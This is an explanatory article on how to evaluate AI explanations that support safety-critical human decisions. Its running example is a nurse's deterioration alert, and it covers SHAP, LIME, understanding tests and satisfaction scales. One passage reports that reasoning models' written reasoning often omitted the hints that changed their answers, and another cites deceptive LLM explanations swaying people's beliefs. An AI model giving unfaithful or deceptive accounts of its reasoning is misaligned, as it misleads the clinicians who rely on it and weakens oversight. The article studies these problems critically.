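# Standards for AI explanations that support human decisions in safety-critical work

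## AI advice, explanations and the people who decide

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops ways to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. It matters most when people must act on the output and a mistake can injure someone, as in hospitals, cockpits and control rooms. In these settings, the AI usually gives advice, such as a risk score or a warning, and a person makes the final decision. An explanation aid is anything that appears with the advice to help that person judge it, from a bar chart of influential factors to a paragraph of text. Researchers have not settled what makes a good explanation aid. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, records a 2025 seminar at which the philosopher Timo Speith reported nearly 250 properties that 160 publications had proposed for evaluating explainable AI systems.

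### A decision on the ward

A nurse on a surgical ward is looking after a 70-year-old man who had a bowel operation two days ago. At two in the morning, his risk score rises from 15% to 45%. An AI model computes this score from his vital signs and laboratory results to estimate his chance of dying on the ward or needing intensive care within 24 hours. The nurse can call the rapid response team, whose critical-care staff come straight to the bedside, or wait half an hour and repeat the readings.

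The patient is invented, but the screen closely resembles a real prototype that Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed to 14 Australian intensive-care nurses and doctors for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. The tool warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead and lists the three main factors behind each warning.

The nurse cannot see directly whether the man is deteriorating or stable, and she must choose between calling and waiting. The two possible errors have very different consequences. If she waits while he deteriorates, he may die. If she calls when he is stable, she pulls a multidisciplinary team away from other work, as *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* (2025) points out. Enough false alarms also teach everyone to ignore the next one.

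Let p be the probability that he is deteriorating, M the harm that a prompt call would prevent, and F the cost of an unneeded call. Waiting costs p × M on average and calling costs (1 − p) × F, so calling is the better choice when

p > F / (F + M).

If a missed deterioration is nineteen times as bad as an unneeded call, she should call whenever the probability of deterioration is above 5%. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%.

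The AI's advice is evidence about p, but weaker evidence than the screen may suggest. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. Depending on the score, only 14.5% to 23.3% of high-risk readings were followed by deterioration within 24 hours. A call can still be right. At 14.5%, it is justified if a miss does at least about six times as much harm as a false alarm. But the number on a screen may not be a probability. The best performer, a machine-learning model named eCART, reached its 23.3% at a score of 97. A hospital has to check calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the AI is right at that confidence, before a nurse can treat a displayed 45% as a 45% probability.

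An explanation adds information about how the model arrived at the score. It can improve this decision only if it leads the nurse to call for help when she otherwise wouldn't have, or not to call when she otherwise would have, and if most of those changes are correct. The only other way it might help the patient is by helping her choose what to do once help arrives.

### What makes the setting safety-critical

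The errors are rare but serious. In the Yale data, 4.6% of patients deteriorated, so a device that always displayed "stable" would be right for more than 95% of stays but miss every patient who deteriorated. Nurses also see few of the model's errors, which makes it hard for them to learn from experience where it fails.

Nurses have little time to act on a warning, though how much depends on the tool, and a nurse with an hour will not spend ten minutes on a chart. At the high-risk threshold, the median warning time was 11 hours for eCART and one hour for the Epic Deterioration Index, which Edelson and colleagues describe as the most widely available score of its kind.

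The AI also lacks information that the person has. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping in an emergency department when the computer flagged an elderly woman for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Protocol called for rapid intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and realised that her kidneys could not clear the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert. He refused, and a physician who overheard them changed the treatment. This is one nurse's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case, but such gaps in information are common. *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) reports that Mayo Clinic nurses' worry about each patient, scored on a five-point scale over 31,159 patient-shifts, predicted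 deterioration within 24 hours. The electronic record is also often out of date. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (2026) notes that staff frequently enter vital signs late or inconsistently.

Hart's story also shows that the person who decides is personally responsible for the decision. If he had given the fluids and the woman had died, he could have been disciplined, even though he was following the software's advice. Decision-makers in this position need reasons they can defend afterwards, whether they follow the alert or override it.

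### The main explanation aids

Feature importance for the whole model ranks the inputs by how much they matter across all patients. On the ward it would be a fixed chart, the same for every patient, perhaps with breathing rate at the top and age further down. The nurse could learn from it which inputs the tool generally relies on, but not why this man's score jumped tonight.

For that she needs feature contributions, which divide one patient's score among his own readings. The most common method for tabular data is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. The contribution of a reading is the average change in the score when that reading joins the others, taken over every order in which they could join. The contributions then add up exactly:

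score = average score + sum of the contributions.

The screen might start from an average of 5%, add 18 points for fast breathing, 15 for the pulse and 9 for low blood pressure, and subtract 2 for a normal temperature, which makes 45%. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) produces a similar chart in a different way. The software makes many slightly altered copies of the man's readings, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the model for readings close to his. The chart shows the nurse the weights in that sum. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, cautions that such explanations approximate the model, do not describe causes in the body, and can be unstable.

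Explanation methods can also contradict each other. In one of the cases that Rahman and colleagues used, the top factor from one method was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, while none of the three factors from the other method matched it. The clinicians were mostly untroubled by such contradictions, provided the alert was right. One doctor preferred a method's factors because "it fits with my ground truth". The doctor was judging plausibility, which is how well an explanation fits what a person already believes. Nobody at the bedside can check faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reports what drove the output. The researchers had also picked only cases in which the prediction was correct, so the clinicians' lack of concern is less reassuring than it seems.

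Heatmaps show which parts of an image most affected a model's output, much as contributions do for readings. If the man had a chest X-ray and another model read it, a method such as Grad-CAM would tint the patches of lung that most affected the output. The nurse would see where to look, but not which features of those patches mattered.

Similar past cases are easier to grasp. The screen might show five earlier patients with readings like his, two of whom went to intensive care. How useful these cases are depends on how the software measures similarity, because five patients who had the same pulse but a different operation may be no guide at all.

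A counterfactual describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. For example, if the pulse had been 85 instead of 118, the score would be 30%. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German clinicians the same heart-failure case with three explanations of one prediction. The clinicians valued counterfactuals for pointing towards action, but the researchers warn against inferring treatment steps directly from them. A drug that slows the pulse would lower the man's score without treating an internal bleed.

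The same clinicians liked SHAP best and found rules too superficial. The rules they saw came from Anchors, a method that finds conditions sufficient to fix the output almost regardless of the other inputs. For example, if breathing is above 22 a minute and the pulse is above 110, the alert fires. Rawshan (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, reports that people find decision-tree rules harder to recall and apply than simple weights, although rules look like the protocols nurses already use.

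A confidence display shows how far to trust the number. It could give a range, such as 25% to 65%, or warn that the training data included few patients like this one. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and can't be removed with more data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of relevant data. The nurse should react differently to each. If the training data included thousands of similar men and about half deteriorated, 45% is a real estimate of risk. If it included almost none, the number is close to a guess, and she should give more weight to her own examination. A doctor in the Australian interviews asked for "shades of confidence" of this kind.

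A language model can also write a rationale in ordinary prose. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes using SHAP to extract the top three factors behind a prediction, then prompting GPT-4o to turn them into a short explanation, with added constraints to limit invention. On a hospital ward, the result might read, "His risk has risen because he is breathing faster and his pulse is up, which suggests an infection." The factors don't mention infection. The language model added it, and a reader has no way to tell which reasons came from the predictive model.

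### Why researchers expected explanations to help

The original vision of XAI, which Simone Stumpf dates to 2016, was that explanations would increase users' knowledge of the AI and so produce appropriate trust, even in users with no technical background. Tomsett and colleagues spell out the reasoning for high-stakes work. People work well with an AI adviser when they know roughly where it goes wrong. They normally learn this through long use, but a soldier or clinician may have to rely on an unfamiliar system when the first decision counts. They argue that the system should therefore supply this knowledge with each piece of advice.

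In their military example, an analyst receives a model's classification of an enemy vehicle, with an explanation showing that the model relied on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints several types of vehicle the same way, and so discounts the output. If a vehicle has a pattern absent from the training data, however, the model has no sound basis for any output. An explanation alone could then mislead the analyst, who instead needs a warning that epistemic uncertainty is high.

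The argument is good but limited, and the paper admits that its example is contrived. The example works because the analyst happens to know the one fact that exposes the error, and because the error is visible in the explanation. Hart's patient is a harder case. A chart of contributions would have correctly shown low blood pressure raising the sepsis score. But the important fact was the patient's kidney failure, and to catch that from the chart, a nurse would have had to notice that it was missing.

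### Who needs what from an explanation

Other people want explanations of the same model for other purposes. A developer wants to find out why it fails and fix it, and an auditor wants to know whether it meets requirements across all patients. *Explainability in Focus* even calls reliance and joint human-AI performance irrelevant to auditing, though these matter most on the ward.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 XAI experts and 32 online workers with investment experience to rate twelve qualities of explanations for different uses on a five-point scale. For decision support, communicating uncertainty scored highest at 4.31, narrowly ahead of openness about the explanation's own limits and faithfulness. For auditing, faithfulness scored highest at 4.66. The small gaps between the top scores mean little, but completeness,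 the extent to which the explanation covers everything the AI uses, scored 4.28 for auditing and only 3.34 for decision support. These ratings are opinions about what would help, and the participants did not use explanations to make decisions. The ratings still fit hospital wards, where clinicians have less time than auditors to examine dozens of factors.

Patients are the easiest people to overlook. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) considers a clinician facing a high-risk alert and observes that designing for the clinician can exclude the patient. It adds that a senior cardiologist and an overworked resident have different amounts of time and attention for an explanation. According to *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), hospital managers want clinicians to accept the system, while patients need correct and fair decisions; the European AI Act assigns legal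 roles to developers, hospitals and regulators. The managers' and patients' aims can conflict, because clinicians may accept a system that gives wrong advice. An aid that persuaded nurses to follow every alert would satisfy a manager who measures acceptance, but it would have harmed Hart's patient.

### Five standards and the chain between them

For the decision-maker, the question of whether an explanation is good breaks down into five standards:

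1. Understanding is her tested ability to say how the AI behaves, for instance by predicting its score for a new patient.
2. Explanation satisfaction is her own rating of how well the explanation serves her, which researchers often collect with a questionnaire by Robert Hoffman and colleagues.
3. Uncertainty awareness is her ability to tell the cases where the AI is likely to be right from those where it is likely to be wrong.
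4. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, because she can tell the difference. She can fail by overreliance, following wrong advice, or by underreliance, rejecting right advice.
5. Decision quality is how good the final choices are, given what each kind of error costs.

Xinru Wang and Ming Yin have proposed three of these, understanding, uncertainty awareness and well-placed trust, as properties that any explanation should have.

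The hope is that each of the five leads to the next. The nurse would find the explanation useful enough to keep reading it, and so come to understand the model. That would help her spot the alerts that are probably wrong and follow the others. As a result, fewer patients would deteriorate unnoticed and fewer teams would respond to false alarms.

Each link needs its own test, because any one can fail even when the others hold. A nurse may like a chart that explains the AI's scores but still mispredict the next score. She may understand the model well but not realize that a patient is unlike anyone in its training data. She may doubt an alert but follow it because the protocol requires her to. Or she may rely on the AI sensibly but decide no better than before, if the explanation only repeats what she had already seen at the bedside.

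In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from a language model made people follow AI predictions more often without raising their average accuracy, because they also followed wrong predictions more often. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined the effect of citations. When physicians judged that a cited source supported the advice, those who had started out wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without such support. But those who had started out right resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% without such support. The physicians rated the sources themselves, so some of the difference may reflect how convincing they already found the advice. Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings*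 (2025) summarises an experiment with over 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, in which explanations did not consistently offset the harm from misleading AI.

Much of the field has not run such tests. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) examined 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* and hold that the value of these methods still needs to be proven in practice. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 studies of AI in cardiology. Almost half of those studies did not evaluate their explanations, and only 11% relied on feedback from healthcare professionals.

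## Does the user understand the AI?

Most evaluations of explanations measure understanding, trust and performance, as Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues note, but researchers define each of these in several ways. Two studies that tested quite different knowledge can both report that an explanation improved understanding.

### Three kinds of understanding

The nurse whose patient's risk score has jumped to 45% may understand the explanation, the model or the case. She understands the explanation if she can read the chart and knows that +18 beside "fast breathing" means 18 points on the score. She understands the model if she can say roughly what score it would give someone else. She understands the case if she knows what is wrong with her patient.

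A user can have one kind of understanding without the others. An analyst who predicts the AI tool's scores accurately may be unable to help at the bedside, where an experienced nurse who has never seen the tool may suspect internal bleeding within a minute. Users also want different kinds of understanding. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), a study of AI for identifying birds, participants wanted explanations to show them how the AI reasoned, help them give it better inputs, and improve their own birdwatching.

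Only knowledge of how the model behaves counts as understanding the AI.

### Five tests

Psychologists call a person's beliefs about how a system works a mental model. *Loss in Value*, by Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, lists four tasks that Robert Hoffman's group recommends for measuring a mental model: predicting what the AI will do, recounting one's own reasoning, drawing a diagram of the system, and explaining the system in words. Prediction is the most common. The tests below include two of these tasks and three others that test the same knowledge in other ways.

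One way to test whether users understand an AI tool is to ask them to predict its output. A nurse studies some patients along with the tool's scores and explanations. She then gets a new patient with the score hidden: "Breathing 24 a minute, pulse 96, temperature 38.4, age 55. Will the tool raise an alert?" She earns a point if her answer matches the tool's output, regardless of what later happened to the patient. The test should include about as many alerts as non-alerts, because if 90% of the cases were non-alerts, she could score 90% by always answering "no". A second group should take the same test after seeing the scores without explanations, since people also learn from examples alone.

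Right-or-wrong marking wastes information when the AI has several options. Suppose an adviser values calling the team at 0.80, repeating the readings at 0.78 and routine care at 0.20, and so recommends calling. A nurse who predicted "repeat the readings" was nearly right. The measure that Hamid and colleagues used captures this:

loss in value = value the AI gives its own choice − value it gives the choice the person predicted.

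She loses 0.02, and a colleague who predicted routine care loses 0.60.

Hamid and colleagues tried both kinds of marking on 69 people with no background in AI, who made 17 predictions about a program playing an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe. Half saw the original explanations and half saw a redesign. The groups differed noticeably on one move when marked right or wrong, and on six when marked by loss in value. The redesign included a list of the program's five best moves from the previous turn. Picking from this list worked well on three of the six moves, when the game was going much as before. On the other three, the game had just changed course, but people still picked from the outdated list. Relying on a shortcut like this, which fails when the situation changes, could be dangerous on a hospital ward.

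The tester can ask the user to predict the effect of a change: "The tool gives this man 45%. If he were breathing 16 times a minute instead of 26, and nothing else changed, what would the score be?" The tester then reruns the model with the new value and gives a point for any answer within, say, five percentage points. Some questions should involve changes that make no difference, to catch users who think every input matters. None should repeat a change that the explanation has already shown, because that would only test memory.

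A tester can ask the user to rank five readings by how much each moved the score. The tester can then count how many of the user's top three are right, or compare the whole ranking with the correct one using a rank correlation. If the correct ranking comes from the same chart the user has just studied, the test measures whether the user can read the chart. It measures understanding of the model only if the tester works out the ranking independently, for instance by changing the inputs and watching the output.

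In an **error-spotting test**, a clinician reviews 20 patients with the tool's alerts and marks the ones the tool got wrong. Her score is the share of the tool's errors she marks minus the share of its correct outputs she marks. If she marks six of eight errors and three of twelve correct outputs, she scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. A clinician who marks everything scores zero. A good clinician can do well from medical knowledge alone, so this test also needs a comparison group that doesn't see the explanation.

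One way to test understanding is to ask users to describe the tool in their own words, with a prompt such as "A colleague is using the tool for the first time tonight. Tell her how it decides when to alert." Two markers, who don't know which explanation each user saw, give a point for each correct statement on a prepared list, such as "it can't see the nursing notes", and subtract one for each false statement. Written answers can expose misconceptions that nobody thought to ask about. But they favour people who write well, and a tired nurse at the end of a shift may know more than she writes down.

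### Feeling that one understands

Asking people to rate the sentence "I understand how this tool works" from 1 to 7 is much easier than testing their understanding, but it measures their confidence, which can be badly wrong.

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth". They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out, step by step, how the device worked and rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower. People had mistaken familiarity with the device and the names of its parts for knowledge of how the parts worked together.

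A feature chart seems likely to produce the same illusion. The nurse knows what breathing rate is and why fast breathing is a bad sign, so every line of the chart makes sense to her. She understands the physiology, but she may have no idea whether the tool would raise an alert for a patient with a normal breathing rate and very low blood pressure. A tester can check for the illusion by asking for the rating before and after one of the tests above. Satisfaction scales won't reveal it because they measure how well she thinks the explanation serves her.

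### Plausible explanations that are unfaithful

All of this assumes that the explanation is faithful. If it is wrong about what drove the output, a nurse who studies it carefully will learn something false.

Suppose the tool has learned from old records that doctors tend to order a lactate blood test when they are already worried. The order itself now raises a patient's score, whatever the result, but the explanation lists only fast breathing and a rising pulse. Any nurse would accept those reasons, since the patient is breathing fast and fast breathing is dangerous. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because it leaves out the effect of the lactate order. If the hospital then starts ordering lactate for every surgical patient, scores will rise across the ward, and the nurse, who thinks the score depends on breathing, won't be able to tell why.

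Asking users which explanation they prefer does not guard against this. Participants in *Help Me Help the AI* liked explanations that broke an identification down into the features birdwatchers use, partly because they resembled human reasoning. The researchers had mocked up the explanations, so participants could not have liked them for being faithful to how the AI worked.

Faithfulness has to be tested on the model itself. One test, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the inputs that an explanation method ranks highest and retrains the model. If those inputs mattered, the model should perform much worse. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) recounts that, by this test, many popular methods identified important inputs no better than random choice did. The same paper cites a benchmark in which seven kinds of heatmap for chest X-rays all did significantly worse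 than radiologists. The X-ray result is harder to interpret because a heatmap that misses the diseased area may be unfaithful, or it may faithfully show that the model relied on the wrong part of the image.

### When two methods disagree about one patient

Explanation methods often give different answers, which is a concern. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because different methods use different scales. Instead, they compared which factors ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the output up or down. The researchers turned these comparisons into scores.

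Here are two invented explanations of the man's 45%. Method A is the SHAP chart from earlier, with age added at zero. Method B is LIME.

| Factor | Method A | Rank in A | Method B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast breathing | +18 | 1 | +0.30 | 1 |
| Fast pulse | +15 | 2 | +0.10 | 4 |
| Low blood pressure | +9 | 3 | −0.16 | 3 |
| Normal temperature | −2 | 4 | −0.03 | 5 |
| Age | 0 | 5 | +0.24 | 2 |

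Each factor's rank depends on its size, ignoring the sign. The top three in A are breathing, pulse and blood pressure, and in B they are breathing, age and blood pressure. Two of the three match, so the agreement on top factors is 2/3, or 0.67.

Sign agreement also requires the shared factors to push the score in the same direction. Breathing raises the score in both lists, but low blood pressure raises it in A and lowers it in B. Only one of the three factors meets this requirement, so sign agreement is 1/3, or 0.33. A nurse would care more about the disagreement over blood pressure than about any other in the table.

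Rank correlation uses the whole list. For each factor, take the difference d between its two ranks. With n factors,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

The differences are 0, 2, 0, 1 and 3, and their squares add up to 14. The result is 1 − 84/120 = 0.30, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

Krishna and colleagues used such scores to compare six methods on four datasets. For a neural network predicting whether defendants would reoffend, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. On news articles, where each word is a factor, most pairs ranked the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when they scored patches of a picture, but two methods that score single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. The researchers also showed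 pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with these methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Explanation methods can also disagree about medical text. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) describes a research abstract that a language model correctly classified as concerning the nervous system. Five methods each listed the pieces of text that mattered most, and no piece appeared in all five lists. Only 20% of the pieces listed by either SHAP or LIME were listed by both.

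It would be natural to conclude that at least one method must be wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows with a tiny example why that doesn't follow. Imagine a tool with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the rule

score = fast breathing × fast pulse.

The man has both signs, so his score is 1. Any method for dividing the credit between them needs a starting point. One option is a patient with neither sign. If fast breathing is added first, the score stays at 0 until the pulse is added, so the pulse gets all the credit. In the opposite order, breathing gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives each sign half. If the starting point is instead a patient who is already breathing fast, only the pulse changes, so it gets all the credit. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions, and a nurse cannot know which one she is looking at unless the chart shows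 the starting point.

The example could also mislead anyone taking the tests above. Slowing his breathing would reduce the score to zero, but someone who sees a chart showing one half for each sign might guess that the score would only halve.

Changing the model can change the explanation, even when the predictions stay the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models with equivalent predictions, across 24 datasets, and found that their explanations diverged depending on the type of model. A hospital could therefore replace its tool with another that gives equivalent scores, and nurses would see different reasons for them.

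Agreement between methods is mildly reassuring at best. Two methods that make the same simplifying assumption can agree and both be wrong.

### Written reasoning from language models

A language model can explain its own answer in fluent prose, which feels more like hearing from a colleague than reading a chart. But the model generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may not describe the computation behind the answer. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Randl and colleagues that these explanations often do not faithfully reflect how the model reached its decision.

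Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested this by adding hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models are now old, and the rates for current ones may differ. On a ward, the hint could be a line in the notes saying that the consultant suspects sepsis. The model might base its answer on that line but cite only white cell counts in its reasoning, and the nurse would think she had two independent opinions.

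Bad explanations can also sound convincing. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

### What wrong explanations do to people

Spitzer and colleagues tested whether a wrong explanation can do harm even when the advice is right. They recruited 160 people online to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six buildings alone, then twelve with whatever help their group received, and finally six more alone. One group received no help. The other three received correct answers from GPT-4o, one group with no explanations, one with correct explanations and one with incorrect explanations. The incorrect explanations pointed to things visible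 in the photograph but described the features of a different style.

| Group | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While participants still had the AI's help, those who saw incorrect explanations did significantly worse than those who saw correct ones. The AI's answer was right every time, so some participants evidently rejected a correct answer.

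The last column comes from a test in which participants, no longer assisted by the AI, described in their own words what distinguishes the styles. A language model marked each description from 0 to 5, and its marks agreed well with those of two human markers. People who had seen incorrect explanations gave the worst descriptions. They had often given the right answer but learned the wrong reasons for it. The researchers call this a misinformation effect, after the finding in memory research that false information can distort what people remember of an event.

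The effect is less solid than the paper's abstract suggests. The description scores were significantly lower only when compared with the group that saw answers alone. For the final six buildings, the gap between correct and incorrect explanations could be due to chance (p = 0.085), and the group with incorrect explanations still did better than on its first attempt. The session took about 15 minutes, whereas nurses would see a tool's explanations for months. That could make the damage worse, but nurses would also have their own knowledge to help them resist it.

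The second study suggests that knowledge only partly protects users. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) had 136 people identify birds, and classed 83 of them as experts using a short test. Each person named a bird, saw the AI's answer with an explanation, and then answered again. The explanation was either a sentence or three pictures of supposedly similar birds. The researchers arranged the twelve birds so that the AI's right answers came with correct and incorrect explanations equally often, as did its wrong answers. An explanation counted as correct if it fitted the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

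Correct picture explanations could therefore mislead people. Experts who had named the bird correctly and then received wrong advice kept their own answer 57% of the time when the pictures didn't fit the advice, but only 29% of the time when all three pictures showed the species the AI had named. Non-experts who had started out wrong were 26 percentage points less likely to take correct advice when the pictures didn't fit it. In both cases, people seem to have treated a good fit between explanation and advice as a sign that the advice was right. Text explanations showed no such pattern for experts and made little difference to whether non-experts took correct advice. The study found no clear effect of explanation correctness on how many birds people finally got right.

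Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) report a similar result for logic puzzles, where misleading explanations influenced people even though the advice was accurate. They call this the "XAI halo effect".

These experiments tested explanations that were factually wrong or did not match the advice, but an unfaithful explanation can be factually correct and match the advice. In the lactate example, everything on the nurse's screen about breathing and pulse was medically sound, so she would have had even less chance of noticing a problem than the participants did.

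### Do good decisions require understanding the model?

Some evidence suggests that users don't understand the AI, even when its explanations improve their decisions. In a study of loan decisions (Cau, 2025), counterfactual explanations were less understandable than other kinds but made people's decisions more accurate. Ning Wang has also found that people's decisions can improve without their reporting better understanding. Similarly, doctors have long prescribed some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective.

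A related argument is that people mainly need to be able to check the advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help a person and an AI together do better than either would alone, and that they help when they let the person verify the answer. If an alert cites a blood pressure of 85 over 50, the nurse can measure it again, which requires her to understand the patient and the reading but not the model.

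Understanding the AI matters most when conditions change. The tic-tac-toe players did well with their list of five moves until the game changed. A nurse who has learned only that the alerts are usually right is in the same position when the tool is used on an unusual patient. Drug trials don't fully resolve this problem, because a trial shows only how well something works for patients like those in the trial.

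*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that research into how models work should be judged by whether it leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made. Its example is a radiologist, who needs to know whether an AI's diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features and gets little from learning which pixels were active. On this view, users need some understanding of how the AI works, but only the part that bears on whether to believe its output.

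How much a nurse needs to understand about an AI alert tool depends on what she can check. If the alert concerns something she can see or measure now, she will usually learn more from examining the patient than from the model. If it warns that a patient who looks well will collapse in eight hours, she has nothing to examine yet, so her only grounds for doubting the alert are what she knows about when the tool goes wrong.

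## Is the user satisfied with the explanation?

Asking a nurse whether she likes an alert tool's explanations takes two minutes, and many researchers do only that instead of testing what she understands. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, cite a review that found much of the field evaluates explanations with questionnaires and interviews about satisfaction.

### Goodness and satisfaction

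Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, distinguish explanation goodness from explanation satisfaction. Goodness concerns qualities of the explanation itself, such as clarity and precision, which a researcher can judge away from actual use. Satisfaction is the degree to which users feel that they understand the AI, which they can report only after working with it and its explanations. Hoffman and colleagues think both measures are needed because what counts as an explanation depends on what a person already knows and is trying to do. A chart that a researcher rates highly may therefore be no use to a nurse on a night shift.

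Researchers judge the goodness of an explanation with a checklist of seven yes-or-no questions. The people who built the system should not be the ones to fill it in. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on the AI's output in their normal work, while the AI experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance figures. AI experts who fill in the checklist may therefore approve an explanation that clinicians can't use, even if they had no part in building the system.

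The checklist and the satisfaction scale differ less than their definitions suggest, mainly in who answers them and when. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) gives the current versions, in which six of the seven checklist topics are also on the scale. One of these topics is whether the explanation is satisfying, which is a strange thing to judge for someone else.

### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

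Users rate seven statements from 1 to 5, where 5 means "I agree strongly". Here are some invented ratings from the nurse for her chart of feature contributions.

| Statement, shortened | Rating |
|---|---|
| I know how the tool works | 5 |
| The explanation is satisfying | 4 |
| It has enough detail | 4 |
| It seems complete | 4 |
| It tells me how to use the tool | 4 |
| It is useful to my goals | 4 |
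| It shows me how accurate the tool is | 1 |

Her total of 26 out of 35, an average of 3.7, looks respectable even though she gave the lowest possible mark to the only statement about accuracy. Her 5 for the first statement is her opinion of her own understanding, and she may understand less than she thinks.

To build the scale, Hoffman and colleagues took the main attributes of a satisfying explanation from the psychological literature and wrote nine statements. At a meeting of XAI researchers sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, 35 people marked each statement as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The researchers then calculated a content validity ratio, which works like this:

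ratio = (raters who approve − half of all raters) / half of all raters.

The ratio is 0 if half the raters approve of a statement and 1 if they all do. Hoffman and colleagues counted both "essential" and "useful" as approval, whereas the original method counts only "essential". Even so, the ratio averaged 0.43 both for raters with doctorates and for those who called themselves researchers, meaning about 72% approved. Computer scientists averaged 0.60 and the remaining raters 0.57. Hoffman and colleagues cite a minimum of 0.50, which two of the four groups did not reach, but they still describe the agreement as reasonably high.

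Two of the original nine statements are missing from the current scale, and both would be useful on a ward. Hoffman and colleagues dropped one, "contains irrelevant details", because many raters found it confusing. It was the only statement where agreeing meant being dissatisfied. The other missing statement says that the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the tool, which is close to the main thing a nurse needs from an explanation.

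People's answers to the statements were consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha was 0.86, where 1 is the usual maximum). But their answers could also be consistent if they were rating their general mood rather than their satisfaction with the explanation.

The researchers also checked whether good explanations scored higher on the scale than bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers at Hoffman's institute rated explanations of everyday technology, such as how cruise control works. Experts wrote the good versions, and the researchers wrote the bad ones, which were sparse and included irrelevant details and some errors. The good versions averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference, but with so few people it narrowly missed statistical significance (p < 0.08). The paper's F statistic of 0.455 doesn't fit that p-value, but 4.55 would, so the decimal point is probably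 misplaced. The averages can't be used as benchmarks because 42.75 is above the scale's current maximum of 35.

The paper concludes that the scale is valid, but eight volunteers are too few to support that conclusion, and none of them was using an AI system to make a decision. The bad explanations were also obviously bad, whereas a hospital would be more worried about a fluent explanation without substance.

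### The System Causability Scale

The main alternative comes from medicine. Andreas Holzinger uses "causability" to mean how far an explanation gives a particular user a causal understanding. In *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, his group called for a way to measure it. Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020) then presented a measure in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, which they modelled on a popular ten-item questionnaire about whether software is easy to use.

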